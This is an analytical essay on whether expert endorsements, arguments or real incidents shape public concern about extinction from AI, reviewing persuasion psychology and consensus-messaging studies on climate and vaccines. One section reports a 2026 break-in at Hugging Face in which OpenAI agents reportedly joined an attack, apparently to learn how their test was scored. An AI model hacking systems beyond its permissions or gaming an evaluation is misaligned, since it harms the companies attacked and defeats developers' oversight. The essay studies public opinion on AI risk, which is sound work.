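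Experts' opinions might affect what people want governments to do more than they affect what people believe. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 7.6 points when it cited scientists, which is statistically significant, and by 3.3 points when it cited the news, which isn't. The difference between the two effects is 4.3 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the experiment can't show whether citing scientists raises support more than citing the news.

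### Why the source may matter more for extinction

Brodeur and colleagues compared two fairly similar sources. They describe the journalist's role as reporting what scientists had found. The news version didn't mention scientists, but it contained the same technical figures, such as 29.2 terawatt-hours a year, and most readers would assume that a reporter hadn't calculated them. Both versions therefore carried some scientific authority. Neither named anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a well-known expert such as Hinton or Bengio.

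It also had no version without a source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) included one when they showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted views by about 9.7 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. But the messages themselves cited experts, so even people who saw no label read an expert endorsement.

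The subject probably matters too. Anyone can look up how much electricity Ireland uses, so a news report is almost as good a source for it as a scientist. But readers can't look up whether AI will cause human extinction, and those who can't judge the reasoning have little to go on except the speaker's judgement. The speaker's expertise could therefore matter more for claims about extinction than for claims about energy use.

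The size of the content's effect does not show whether readers weighed the arguments or simply trusted them. Brodeur and colleagues varied whether the text was positive or negative, but not how well it was reasoned. Someone who believes whatever they have just read would become more optimistic after the positive text and more pessimistic after the negative one, as the table shows. Believing an unfamiliar paragraph because it contains precise figures is closer to trust than to weighing an argument. A badly reasoned version of each text would have shown whether people noticed the difference in reasoning.

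The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the content effect. After reading, people rated what the text claimed about AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100, averaging above 70 for the positive text and below −70 for the negative one. They then gave their own opinion on the same scale, and some may have stayed close to the number they had just chosen. The control group never answered the first question. This problem would affect both sources about equally, so it casts more doubt on the content effects of 20 and 30 points than on the lack of a difference between scientists and journalists.

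The average difference could also be small because people who trust scientists and people who don't reacted in opposite ways. Brodeur and colleagues planned to check this but left it for future work.

The negative text was only about electricity and emissions, but it lowered people's expectations of how AI would affect humanity by 10.5 points. The drop was 10.1 points when the source was scientists and 10.9 when it was the news. The overall drop was smaller, at 7.7 points, when the researchers didn't adjust for participants' characteristics. The positive text had no clear effect on these expectations. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe also raised people's ratings of present harms.

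Bad news about AI on one subject therefore seems to make people somewhat gloomier about AI on others. This complicates any test of the extinction argument, because some people who become more worried about extinction after reading the four steps may just have come to like AI less. Giving another group an equally negative text about data centres would show how much of the added worry depends on the argument itself.

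### Experts and influencers on Chinese social media

Another factorial experiment measured fears closer to fear of extinction, but less reliably. In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 Chinese university students 24 invented posts criticising AI on Weibo, a social media platform. Half came from experts' profiles and half from popular accounts without expertise, and each half included both highly emotional and calmer posts. After each post, the students answered questions about their anxiety over AI, including whether it might harm humans in pursuit of a goal.

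Emotional posts made students more anxious than calm ones did, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale when the author was a non-expert and 1.0 when the author was an expert. The difference was larger for experts because their calm posts caused less anxiety than calm posts by non-experts, while emotional posts left students about equally anxious whoever had written them. Students also rated AI as slightly more useful after reading criticism from experts than from others (4.77 against 4.58 out of 7).

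Liu and colleagues attribute the second result to distrust of experts, but their materials suggest simpler explanations. They drew their experts from a group that included AI executives and people who regularly recommend AI products, and such profiles could remind students that AI is useful. They also gave each profile its own two posts, so the experts' words differed from the non-experts', and we can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the posts' content.

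The anxiety results are also less certain than the statistics suggest, because the analysis treats roughly 2,400 ratings as independent. They came from only 102 people, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The study is a reason not to assume that expertise always makes a warning more alarming, but it is weak evidence that expertise reassures people.

A newer Chinese experiment compared more sources. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a survey of 635 adults in April 2026. Each person had to look at one invented Weibo post about a risk from AI for 40 seconds. The risk was either "visible" or "invisible", and the information came from one of six sources:

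- scientists
- well-known science commentators
- governments
- AI companies
- traditional media
- an AI system

Zhang randomly assigned people to the 12 combinations and measured their fear of AI and how credible they found the information. People also reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. Measuring the change in trust is unusual and useful, because it could show whether scientists lose public trust by issuing warnings. Zhang has released the individual responses, but the accompanying description gives no results.

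When the results appear, they will probably be imprecise. With 12 groups, about 53 people saw each combination and about 106 saw each source. A comparison of scientists with AI companies would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.2 that Brodeur and colleagues planned for. For the same chance of detecting that one source's advantage over another depends on the type of risk, the advantage would have to differ between types by about 0.77 standard deviations, which is very large for a single post. The six sources also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, so at least one comparison could easily look significant by chance. And since every post had a source, the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted differently to an anonymous one.

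Two American experiments each include part of what a test of how message and messenger affect concern about extinction from AI would need. In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, a preregistered survey, Mitts and Raviv (2024) randomly varied both the content and the source of media messages. The messages covered racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models. Mitts and Raviv don't give the results in their summary of the study. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The researchers included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They varied the content of the reading but didn't vary who had written it.

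### When a break-in replaced the executives

The Hugging Face incident gave campaigners something new to put in a warning. Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, used it in the second of two rounds of focus groups about AI risk in the summer of 2026. Each round included liberal and conservative men and women. In these *dial tests*, participants turned a dial while listening to a script to show how they felt about each part. The aim was to find a case for safety rules that would appeal to both liberals and conservatives.

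Both scripts began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and proposed regulations. On 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as a reason to take the catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By the next round, on 13 and 20 August, more facts about the break-in had come out. Engagious removed the three executives from the script and explained in simple terms what the OpenAI model had done. It reports that dangers the earlier groups had dismissed as conjecture now seemed real.

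The focus groups can't show that conservatives distrust technology executives but respond to facts. Engagious published neither the sizes of the groups nor their scores, so nobody else can judge how large the "sizable" effect was. It also didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to the script, such as other news about AI.

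Even if the two sets of groups were identical, Engagious removed the executives and added the break-in at the same time. If conservatives disliked hearing from Musk, Altman and Amodei, a script with neither might have done better too. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have answered an objection before anyone raised it.

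A proper test would randomly assign people to one of four scripts, with or without the executives' warnings and with or without the break-in. Confirming the political split would take far more people than focus groups could include. Suppose the warnings raise concern by 4 points out of 100 among liberals and not at all among conservatives. Under the assumptions used earlier for the four-arm experiment, detecting that difference would take about 4,900 people, with 1,225 liberals and 1,225 conservatives who hear the warnings and the same numbers who don't.

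### Why an incident is a third kind of influence

An account of a break-in is a piece of evidence, and how much it should worry someone depends on what else they believe. It differs from an endorsement cue because it would matter even if no expert had said anything about it, and from an abstract argument because it contains no chain of reasoning that leads to extinction.

Take a reader who has heard the four steps and thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will be unable to control the goals of advanced AI. If they can't, she thinks there is a 25% chance of extinction. Ignoring other routes to disaster, her P(doom) is 20% × 25% = 5%. Then she learns about the break-in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence, tells her how to revise the 20%:

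new odds = old odds × (chance of such an incident if AI can't be controlled ÷ chance of it if AI can)

Suppose she thinks such an incident is three times as likely if advanced AI can't be controlled. Her odds rise from 1:4 (20%) to 3:4 (43%), and her P(doom) rises to 43% × 25%, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but one incident could reasonably double a person's estimate in this way without any new expert opinion or argument.

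Someone who has never heard the four steps might learn only that an AI system hacked a company, which is alarming but has no obvious connection to extinction. The incident and the argument should therefore strengthen each other, and a factorial experiment would then find a positive interaction. Engagious always presented the break-in alongside a discussion of future dangers, so its groups can't show whether either would have worked alone.

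People also disagree about the ratio in the formula. In *The Halitosis of Our Times*, a September 2026 post on the Reboot Democracy blog, Anirudh Dinesh blames the break-in on "a chain of poor human decisions" and rejects the idea that a rogue AI escaped. If careless engineers would have caused such an incident whether or not advanced AI can be controlled, the ratio is close to 1 and the reader's 5% should hardly change. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how their test was scored. METR's finding fits the argument better because it suggests that AI systems can do serious harm while pursuing a goal their developers didn't intend. Careless companies may also build more dangerous systems, so carelessness isn't reassuring either.

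Most people can't settle this dispute themselves, so they still have to trust others. They rely on journalists, investigators and OpenAI itself even to know that the break-in happened. But believing a report of an event requires less trust than believing a forecast of extinction. A juror can accept a witness's account of a car crash and still decide for herself who caused it. Similarly, a person can rely on METR for the facts and judge the danger for themselves. If they also rely on METR for what the facts imply for humanity's future, they are deferring to METR about the risk as well.

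A researcher could test whether such a story informs people or only frightens them by having them read one of two equally detailed accounts of a break-in at a technology company. In one, criminals direct an AI system to attack. In the other, the system attacks on its own while trying to do well on a test. Both attacks involve AI and cause the same damage, but only the second is evidence that developers can't control what their systems pursue. If both accounts raised P(doom) equally, readers would be reacting to the hacking or to AI in general, not to what the incident implies about control.

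The Hugging Face break-in is probably too well known for such a test. In October, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported that worries about losing control of AI had "burst into the national conversation" because of the break-in. A real incident that received little publicity would work better.

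## When do people go by the source and when by the argument?

In the experiments on AI, citing scientists instead of journalists made almost no difference. For decades, psychologists have found that the source matters in some experiments and not in others, usually using less interesting topics than AI. Their main explanation is that the source matters most to people who don't care enough about an issue to think it through or can't judge the arguments for themselves.

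### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 psychology students at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating recordings for the campus radio station. Each heard a policy statement arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things independently:

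- **Timing.** The exam would start the following year, when it would affect the students themselves, or in ten years.
- **Source.** The statement came from a national commission on higher education chaired by a Princeton professor, or from a class at a local high school.
- **Arguments.** The strong version gave eight good arguments, such as that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version gave eight poor ones, such as that a friend of the author had taken one and now had a prestigious academic job.

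The same man read every version, and the strong and weak ones were equally long. The table shows how favourably the students then rated the exam, on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Exam starts | Expert, strong | Expert, weak | High school class, strong | High school class, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

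When the exam was a year away, strong arguments beat weak ones by an average of 1.1 units, and the expert source beat the high school class by only 0.1. When it was ten years away, the advantage of strong arguments fell to 0.3 and that of the expert source rose to 0.7.

These numbers are rough because each of the eight groups had only about 18 students. The source's effect was 0.6 units larger for the distant exam, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 0.6, so the result was barely significant. If the true difference were the one Petty and colleagues measured, an experiment of the same size would find a significant result only about half the time. The evidence that argument quality mattered more when the exam was close is somewhat better, with a difference of 0.8 and a similar margin of error.

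The experiment also doesn't show that experts persuaded anyone. Another 18 students heard no statement and gave the exam an average rating of −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments for an exam next year were significantly more favourable than these students. When the exam was ten years away, some students may have turned against the idea because high school pupils had proposed it, which would explain part of the gap between the sources.

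### Two models of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo explain such results with the *elaboration likelihood model*, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. It works roughly as follows:

1. Someone who receives a message needs a reason to think about it carefully, such as a policy that will affect them.
2. They also need to be able to, which takes some knowledge of the subject, enough time and freedom from distraction.
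3. If they have both, they mostly judge the arguments on their merits. Petty and Cacioppo call this the *central route*.
4. If they lack either, they mostly rely on something easier, such as the speaker's expertise. This is the *peripheral route*.

The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people are somewhere in between. The model also predicts that opinions formed by careful thought last longer, resist counterarguments better and influence behaviour more. If so, worry from glancing at a list of famous names should fade sooner than worry from following an argument.

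Shelly Chaiken's *heuristic-systematic model* is similar, with more emphasis on when people stop thinking. In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012) explain that people use simple rules, or heuristics, such as "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness". People make only as much effort as they need to feel confident enough for the purpose at hand. If the rules aren't enough, they examine the evidence in detail, if they can.

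Suppose two people read that Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, and this alone makes each of them 60% confident in their opinion of the danger. The first is answering a survey, and 60% is enough for that. The second is deciding whether to leave her job to work on AI safety and wants to be 90% confident, so she looks for the reasoning behind the statement. The endorsement would probably influence the first person's final opinion more.

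Chaiken (1980) tested the two influences against each other. People who cared little about an issue were more persuaded by a likeable speaker with one argument than by an unlikeable speaker with five, while those who cared more were slightly more persuaded by the unlikeable speaker. But Petty and colleagues point out that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so the number of arguments may itself work as a cue. In their own experiment, they therefore kept the number constant and varied only the quality of the arguments.

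People who care about an issue also examine endorsements more closely. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, in which students read no arguments about a new exam but learned that 80% of their fellow students supported or opposed it, according to a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students who expected to take the exam were more persuaded by the larger poll, while those it wouldn't affect were persuaded about equally by both. The students who expected to take it also thought of their own reasons for the majority's view, and those reasons influenced their opinions.

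This makes it harder to interpret the cue-only arm of an experiment on AI, in which participants see an expert endorsement but no arguments. Someone who reads that hundreds of scientists fear extinction, and feels personally at risk, may start to work out why the scientists are afraid. Part of the endorsement's effect would then come from arguments the reader supplied.

### When the source changes how an argument reads

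The two models differ most clearly on whether people can follow simple rules and think carefully at the same time. In the elaboration likelihood model, the two can overlap somewhat, but one generally loses influence as the other gains it. In Chaiken's model, their effects can also add up or work against each other, and the source can change how people judge the arguments.

Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994), in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing*, tested this with a description of an invented telephone answering machine. The description was attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected magazine that tests products, or to a promotional leaflet from the discount store Kmart. Its arguments for buying the machine were strong, weak or an ambiguous mixture. The researchers told some participants that they were among a few people whose opinions would count heavily, and that the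 machine would be sold in their area. They told others that their individual opinions were unimportant and that it would be sold elsewhere.

| Importance of the task | Arguments | What influenced opinions of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Only the source |
| High | Clear, but at odds with the source | Only the arguments |
| High | Clear, and in line with the source | Both, independently |
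| High | Ambiguous | Both, partly because the source changed how people judged the arguments |

In the last row, people who carefully considered the ambiguous description had more favourable thoughts about the machine when they believed the description came from *Consumer Reports*. The source affected their conclusions even though they were considering the arguments.

The argument for extinction from AI is probably ambiguous to most readers, since even AI Impacts doesn't consider it watertight. Someone who respects Hinton might read the step about AI systems gaining power and think of ways it could happen, while someone who distrusts him might think of ways to stop it. Both would believe they had judged the argument for themselves.

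The gloomy topic could strengthen this effect. In *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994), researchers made students happy or sad before giving them a message from a highly credible source. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source had more influence on the sad students' opinions and biased their thoughts about the message. A text about human extinction could itself make readers sad, though the students' moods didn't come from the message.

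Arguments can also change what people think of the source. In the 1981 experiment, students rated how qualified the speaker was on a scale from 1 to 11. Telling them that the statement came from the commission instead of the high school class raised the average from 5.7 to 6.8, while giving them strong arguments instead of weak ones raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* suggests that people may sometimes judge a speaker's expertise by the quality of the arguments, then trust the speaker accordingly. It shows that the 1981 results are compatible with this, and reports another study in which part of the effect of argument quality came through perceived expertise.

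Even if strong arguments persuade readers more than weak ones, that doesn't prove that readers accepted the reasoning itself. Some may have concluded from a strong argument that the writer was clever and could be trusted on other claims.

### Were the arguments just harder to read?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that there is only one process of persuasion. In their view, source and argument are two kinds of evidence, and people reason from both in the same way, by applying a general rule to a fact. For example, someone might support a ban on the refrigerant freon because freon destroys the ozone layer and they believe anything that does so should be banned. Someone else might support the ban because an environmental scientist does and they believe experts are right.

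Kruglanski and Thompson reviewed 13 well-known experiments and found that the cue was easier to take in than the arguments in all of them. It was usually much shorter, and according to their table it came first in ten. The source and the arguments may have seemed to have such different effects because people with little interest in an issue used whatever was easiest, which happened to be the source.

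The researchers tested this by making the information about the source harder to process. About 100 students at the University of Maryland read a one-page CV of an educator, whose experience was either in university curricula or in physical education for young children. They then read his letter supporting a comprehensive exam, either at universities including their own or only at other universities. In another experiment, 174 students received no information about the source's expertise and read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. The researchers varied the quality of the short and long arguments separately. The table shows the effects on students' opinions of the exam, on a scale from −4 to 4.

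| Comparison | Effect when the exam was distant or elsewhere | Effect when it would affect the students |
|---|---|---|
| Expert instead of inexpert, in a long CV | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| Strong instead of weak, in short arguments read first | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Strong instead of weak, in long arguments read second | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The long CV had the same kind of effect as the arguments in the 1981 experiment, and the short arguments had the same kind of effect as the expert source. Distraction also weakened the effect of the CV. In another experiment, where the exam would affect all the students, the expert was 1.5 points more persuasive than the non-expert. This advantage disappeared when students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading.

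These results are strong evidence that the 1981 experiment partly compared easy information with hard information, but weaker evidence that there is only one process. The educator's letter mixed strong and weak arguments, and Chaiken and Maheswaran would also expect the source to influence careful readers in that case. When Kruglanski and Thompson looked at the thoughts students reported, they found that the long CV mostly affected general thoughts about the exam and arguments students came up with themselves, rather than their judgement of the arguments in the letter. But when they cut the source's background to about 50 words, the source did affect how students judged those arguments, as it had with the answering machine.

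Fifteen sets of commentators responded to the article, including groups led by Petty and Chaiken, and *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999) replied to them. The older models can reasonably be defended on the grounds that neither equates careful thought with thinking about arguments alone. Chaiken and Ledgerwood include thinking about "the person arguing" in the systematic mode, and Petty had written in 1994 that a source's expertise can act as a shortcut, an argument or a reason to pay attention. On this view, a student who studied the educator's CV was thinking carefully, as the models predict people will when an issue affects them.

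This defence makes the models less useful for measuring deference, because people can think hard and still defer. Someone could spend an evening reading about Hinton's career, decide that his judgement is excellent and adopt his view of AI without hearing any reason for it.

### How well the findings have held up

Other experiments found the same pattern as the exam study. In Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, students read adverts featuring either sports stars or ordinary people. The endorser mattered more to students who were less involved with the product, and argument quality mattered more to those who were more involved. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. But a meta-analysis can't remove a flaw that most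 of the original experiments share, so this doesn't answer the objection about difficulty.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated a 1983 experiment that had found argument quality mattered more to people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the 2,365 participants clearly found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones. But argument quality explained only about 3% of the variation in their ratings, and need for cognition made no reliable difference to how much argument quality mattered.

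*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) reports that Petty and Cacioppo pointed out possible limitations of the replication, and that Luttrell, Petty and Xu then obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure. The effect may be real but sensitive to how researchers measure it. However, one of the model's creators ran the successful test. None of this work on need for cognition shows whether the source matters less when an issue is close.

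The way these experiments define a strong argument is also a problem. Areni and Lutz (1988) found in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that earlier tests had mixed up two qualities. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken explain in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that an argument can show that a policy's effects would be desirable or that they are likely to occur. When they varied the two separately in their own experiment, arguments that made the effects look more desirable were more persuasive.

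Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so the four-step argument is only about whether extinction is likely. Students in the older experiments who responded to good reasons for an exam may have been responding to how much they would benefit. If so, those experiments are weaker evidence of how people judge an argument that a disaster will happen.

### What this predicts for extinction from AI

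Most people probably see extinction from AI as distant, judging by Elsey and Moss's survey. People who see it this way are like the students who were told about an exam ten years away, so the names on the 2023 statement should influence them more than the quality of an argument.

AI risk is also a technical subject. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant information evaluated a message critically and hardly changed their opinions. Those who could recall little changed more, apparently because they relied on external cues. So the newcomers at Harvard, whose opinions changed most, may have been responding to something other than Soares's reasoning.

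A danger that feels close and personal should make people pay more attention to the argument. But making a danger feel closer doesn't make it less technical. The Missouri students could easily judge whether a friend's prestigious job was a good reason for an exam, while few people can judge whether developers will be able to control an AI system's goals. The models therefore predict different results for different readers:

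| | Can judge the argument | Can't judge the argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger feels distant** | Mostly the source, because thinking it through isn't worth the effort | The source |
| **Danger feels close** | Mostly the argument | Both, with the source affecting how the argument reads |

A frightened member of the public probably belongs in the bottom right. The Hugging Face break-in may have moved many people there from the top row. If it did, the quality of an argument should matter more to the public now than in 2023, but trusted experts could still have a large influence.

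Fear may also make people less open-minded. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that people who want to defend a belief choose the rules of thumb that suit it. A man who usually trusts scientists but would hate to think that his children are in danger may decide that the ones warning about AI are seeking attention. A closer danger could make both the source and the argument less persuasive to him.

To test the predictions, a researcher could vary the source, the quality of the argument and how close the danger feels. Describing the catastrophe as possible in three years or in 30 would vary closeness, but it could also change how likely people think the catastrophe is. A method Chaiken used in 1980 avoids this problem. She told some participants that they would later discuss the issue they were reading about, and others that they would discuss a different one. This gave the first group a reason to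 think carefully without changing any facts about the issue.

If expecting to discuss AI reduced the effect of the experts' names by 3 points out of 100, such a test would need about 8,700 people to detect the change. That is as many as it would take to detect the interaction in the four-arm experiment, and 60 times as many as Petty and colleagues had in Missouri.

The researcher should also vary the length of the texts, because Kruglanski and Thompson's objection leads to different predictions from a simple reading of the 1981 experiment. The simple reading suggests that the type of information matters, whereas the objection implies that only its difficulty does. The table shows who should respond more to each text in each case.

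| Text | If the type of information matters | If only difficulty matters |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence saying that Hinton and Bengio are worried | People who feel the danger is distant | People who feel the danger is distant |
| A page on their careers and past predictions | People who feel the danger is distant | People who feel the danger is close |
| A one-sentence argument | People who feel the danger is close | People who feel the danger is distant |
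| A full explanation of the four steps | People who feel the danger is close | People who feel the danger is close |

The explanations predict different results only for the two middle texts. Most campaigns would compare a sentence about famous names with a page of reasoning, but that experiment would find the same pattern whichever explanation is correct.

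## What do similar tests on climate, vaccines and politics show?

Researchers have tested the effects of expert endorsements and explanations on other subjects for years, sometimes with tens of thousands of participants. Climate change is the closest match to AI risk because in both cases scientists are warning the public about a danger that few people can assess for themselves.

### Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree

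Most research on consensus messages uses the finding that at least 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The main theory of how such messages work is the *gateway belief model*, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* after an experiment with 1,104 Americans. It has three steps:

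1. The message raises people's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. People who think more scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more.
3. These beliefs and worries make them more supportive of action.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the message on a much larger scale, with 10,527 participants. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day. Both groups saw the number 97, so a tendency to give answers close to any number they had just read couldn't explain the difference between them.

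The last column of the table converts the effects to the 0–100 concern scale from the four-arm example, where the standard deviation was 25.

| What people reported | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval | Equivalent on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 11.8 points |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.12 | 1.5 points |
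| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.15 | 2.5 points |
| Worry | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 1.3 points |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.5 points |

People learned what scientists think, but this hardly changed their own views. There is only moderate evidence that the message raised worry at all, and the data slightly favour no effect on support.

The gateway model could still be right, because an effect that passes through several steps shrinks at each one. Suppose worry rises by a tenth as much as perceived agreement, roughly as in the table, and support rises by half as much as worry. The message would then raise support by 0.47 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Većkalov and colleagues found an effect of that size, but an experiment would need about 39,000 people per arm to detect it reliably. They didn't test whether the change in perceived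 agreement caused the changes in belief and worry.

People who distrusted climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus more than people who trusted them, mainly because they had started with lower estimates. They didn't necessarily defer more, since someone can learn that nearly all climate scientists agree and still think the scientists are wrong. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning from and about scientists* that consensus messages also affect how people see climate scientists. A sceptic might, for instance, take 97% agreement as a sign that scientists are afraid to dissent.

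A third group in the 27-country experiment also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This is closer to a warning about AI because it is about how bad the problem is. Reading both figures had no more effect on worry or support than reading the 97% figure alone. But participants had already guessed about 84% on average for the second figure, so they had little to learn from it.

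The participants were also unusual. Researchers recruited most of them through social media and personal networks, and about two thirds had a university degree. Before reading anything, they estimated on average that 85% of climate scientists agreed about human-caused climate change. People who knew less about the consensus changed their estimates more, so the message might have a larger effect on people who have never heard it.

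### Consensus messages against other messages

Consensus messages have done fairly well when tested against other messages. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* that messages about the scientific consensus had the strongest effect on the belief that the world has warmed over the past century, though only by a few points.

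Expert opinion came last in Grace and Young's polls about AI, perhaps because the 5% figure in their text was lower than most participants' own estimates. The climate message, by contrast, gives a higher level of expert agreement than most people expect.

A larger comparison was less favourable to consensus messages. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 treatments on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The consensus treatment was one sentence saying that 99% of expert climate scientists agree, with a pie chart. It didn't come top on any of the four outcomes:

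| Outcome | Most effective treatment | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Reading about recent disasters nearby and describing how climate change will affect one's own community | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share information online | Reading frightening messages about the consequences | 12.1 points |
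| Doing a tedious task to pay for tree planting | None | None |

None of the treatments explained how greenhouse gases warm the planet, so the comparison shows how well consensus works relative to fear and personal relevance, but not relative to reasoning. The most effective treatments for belief and policy support also asked people to write something, which takes longer than reading a sentence. Some of the longer treatments reduced tree planting, probably because people had lost patience.

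Frightening messages lowered support for climate policies among people who doubted climate change, even though they made people more willing to share information. Someone judging an AI campaign by how often people share its posts could easily miss a similar loss of support.

Vlasceanu and colleagues report that the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But Romania had only 411 participants across 12 groups, about 34 per group, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

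### Explaining how the greenhouse effect works

The climate equivalent of the four-step argument about AI is an explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the Earth. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, and the Earth gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy leaves more slowly and the Earth warms.

In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) asked 270 park visitors and college students in San Diego to explain global warming. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described the role of visible and infrared light. Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening. Most of them must have believed it for reasons other than understanding the mechanism, such as trust in scientists or news about melting ice. Many people who fear AI may likewise be unable to explain how it could cause extinction.

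Ranney and Clark then had people read a 400-word explanation of the mechanism. Among 80 students in Berkeley, average knowledge of the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a 0-to-9 scale, while acceptance of global warming rose only from 6.2 to 6.5 on a 1-to-9 scale. About four days later, acceptance was still 6.4. Among 38 people recruited online, acceptance rose from 6.3 to 6.6 and stayed there for at least several days. As with the consensus message, people learned a lot from the explanation but changed their opinions only a little.

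The increase among the Berkeley students was about 4% of the scale's range. The 27-country consensus message probably raised belief in human causation by about 2% of the range, judging by how widely answers to a nearly identical question varied in *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025). The studies differ too much to show that an explanation is twice as persuasive as a consensus message. Ranney and Clark mostly compared the same people before and after reading, without a group that read something else. Their participants also spent longer on the subject and answered different questions.

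Another of their experiments gives a reason not to assume that factual messages work through careful reasoning. When they gave students misleading statistics, such as the fact that the Earth cooled slightly between 1940 and 1975, acceptance of global warming fell. In a separate experiment, seven representative statistics raised it from 6.4 to 6.8. In both cases, people's views shifted in the direction the statistics supported. One of the seven statistics was about the scientific consensus, so even that experiment didn't test evidence without expert endorsement.

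Evidence and explanation may also reinforce each other. In three high-school classes, students learned the mechanism of climate change along with either key climate statistics or unrelated ones. After 34 days, those given the climate statistics remembered about twice as much of the mechanism. The study had only 63 students, but it suggests that describing a real AI incident could help people remember the argument about AI risk.

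### What Czech doctors thought of the vaccine

The best evidence that expert agreement can change behaviour comes from COVID-19 vaccines. In February 2021, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors for *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or wanted to be. Members of the public guessed, on average, that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%.

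In March, the researchers showed the doctors' answers to a random half of 2,101 Czech adults. They then asked everyone repeatedly, until the end of November, whether they had been vaccinated. From July, when all adults could easily get a vaccine, people who had seen the doctors' answers were 3.5 to 4.4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose, depending on which background characteristics the researchers adjusted for. The margin of error is about 3 points either way. In those months, 70% to 75% of the control group had had a dose, so seeing three charts once seems to have persuaded about one in seven of those who would otherwise have gone without.

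A survey by a different company gave nearly identical answers, and checks of official vaccination certificates supported them, which is evidence that people weren't exaggerating to please the researchers. The effect was concentrated among people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccines, as would be expected if the correction caused it.

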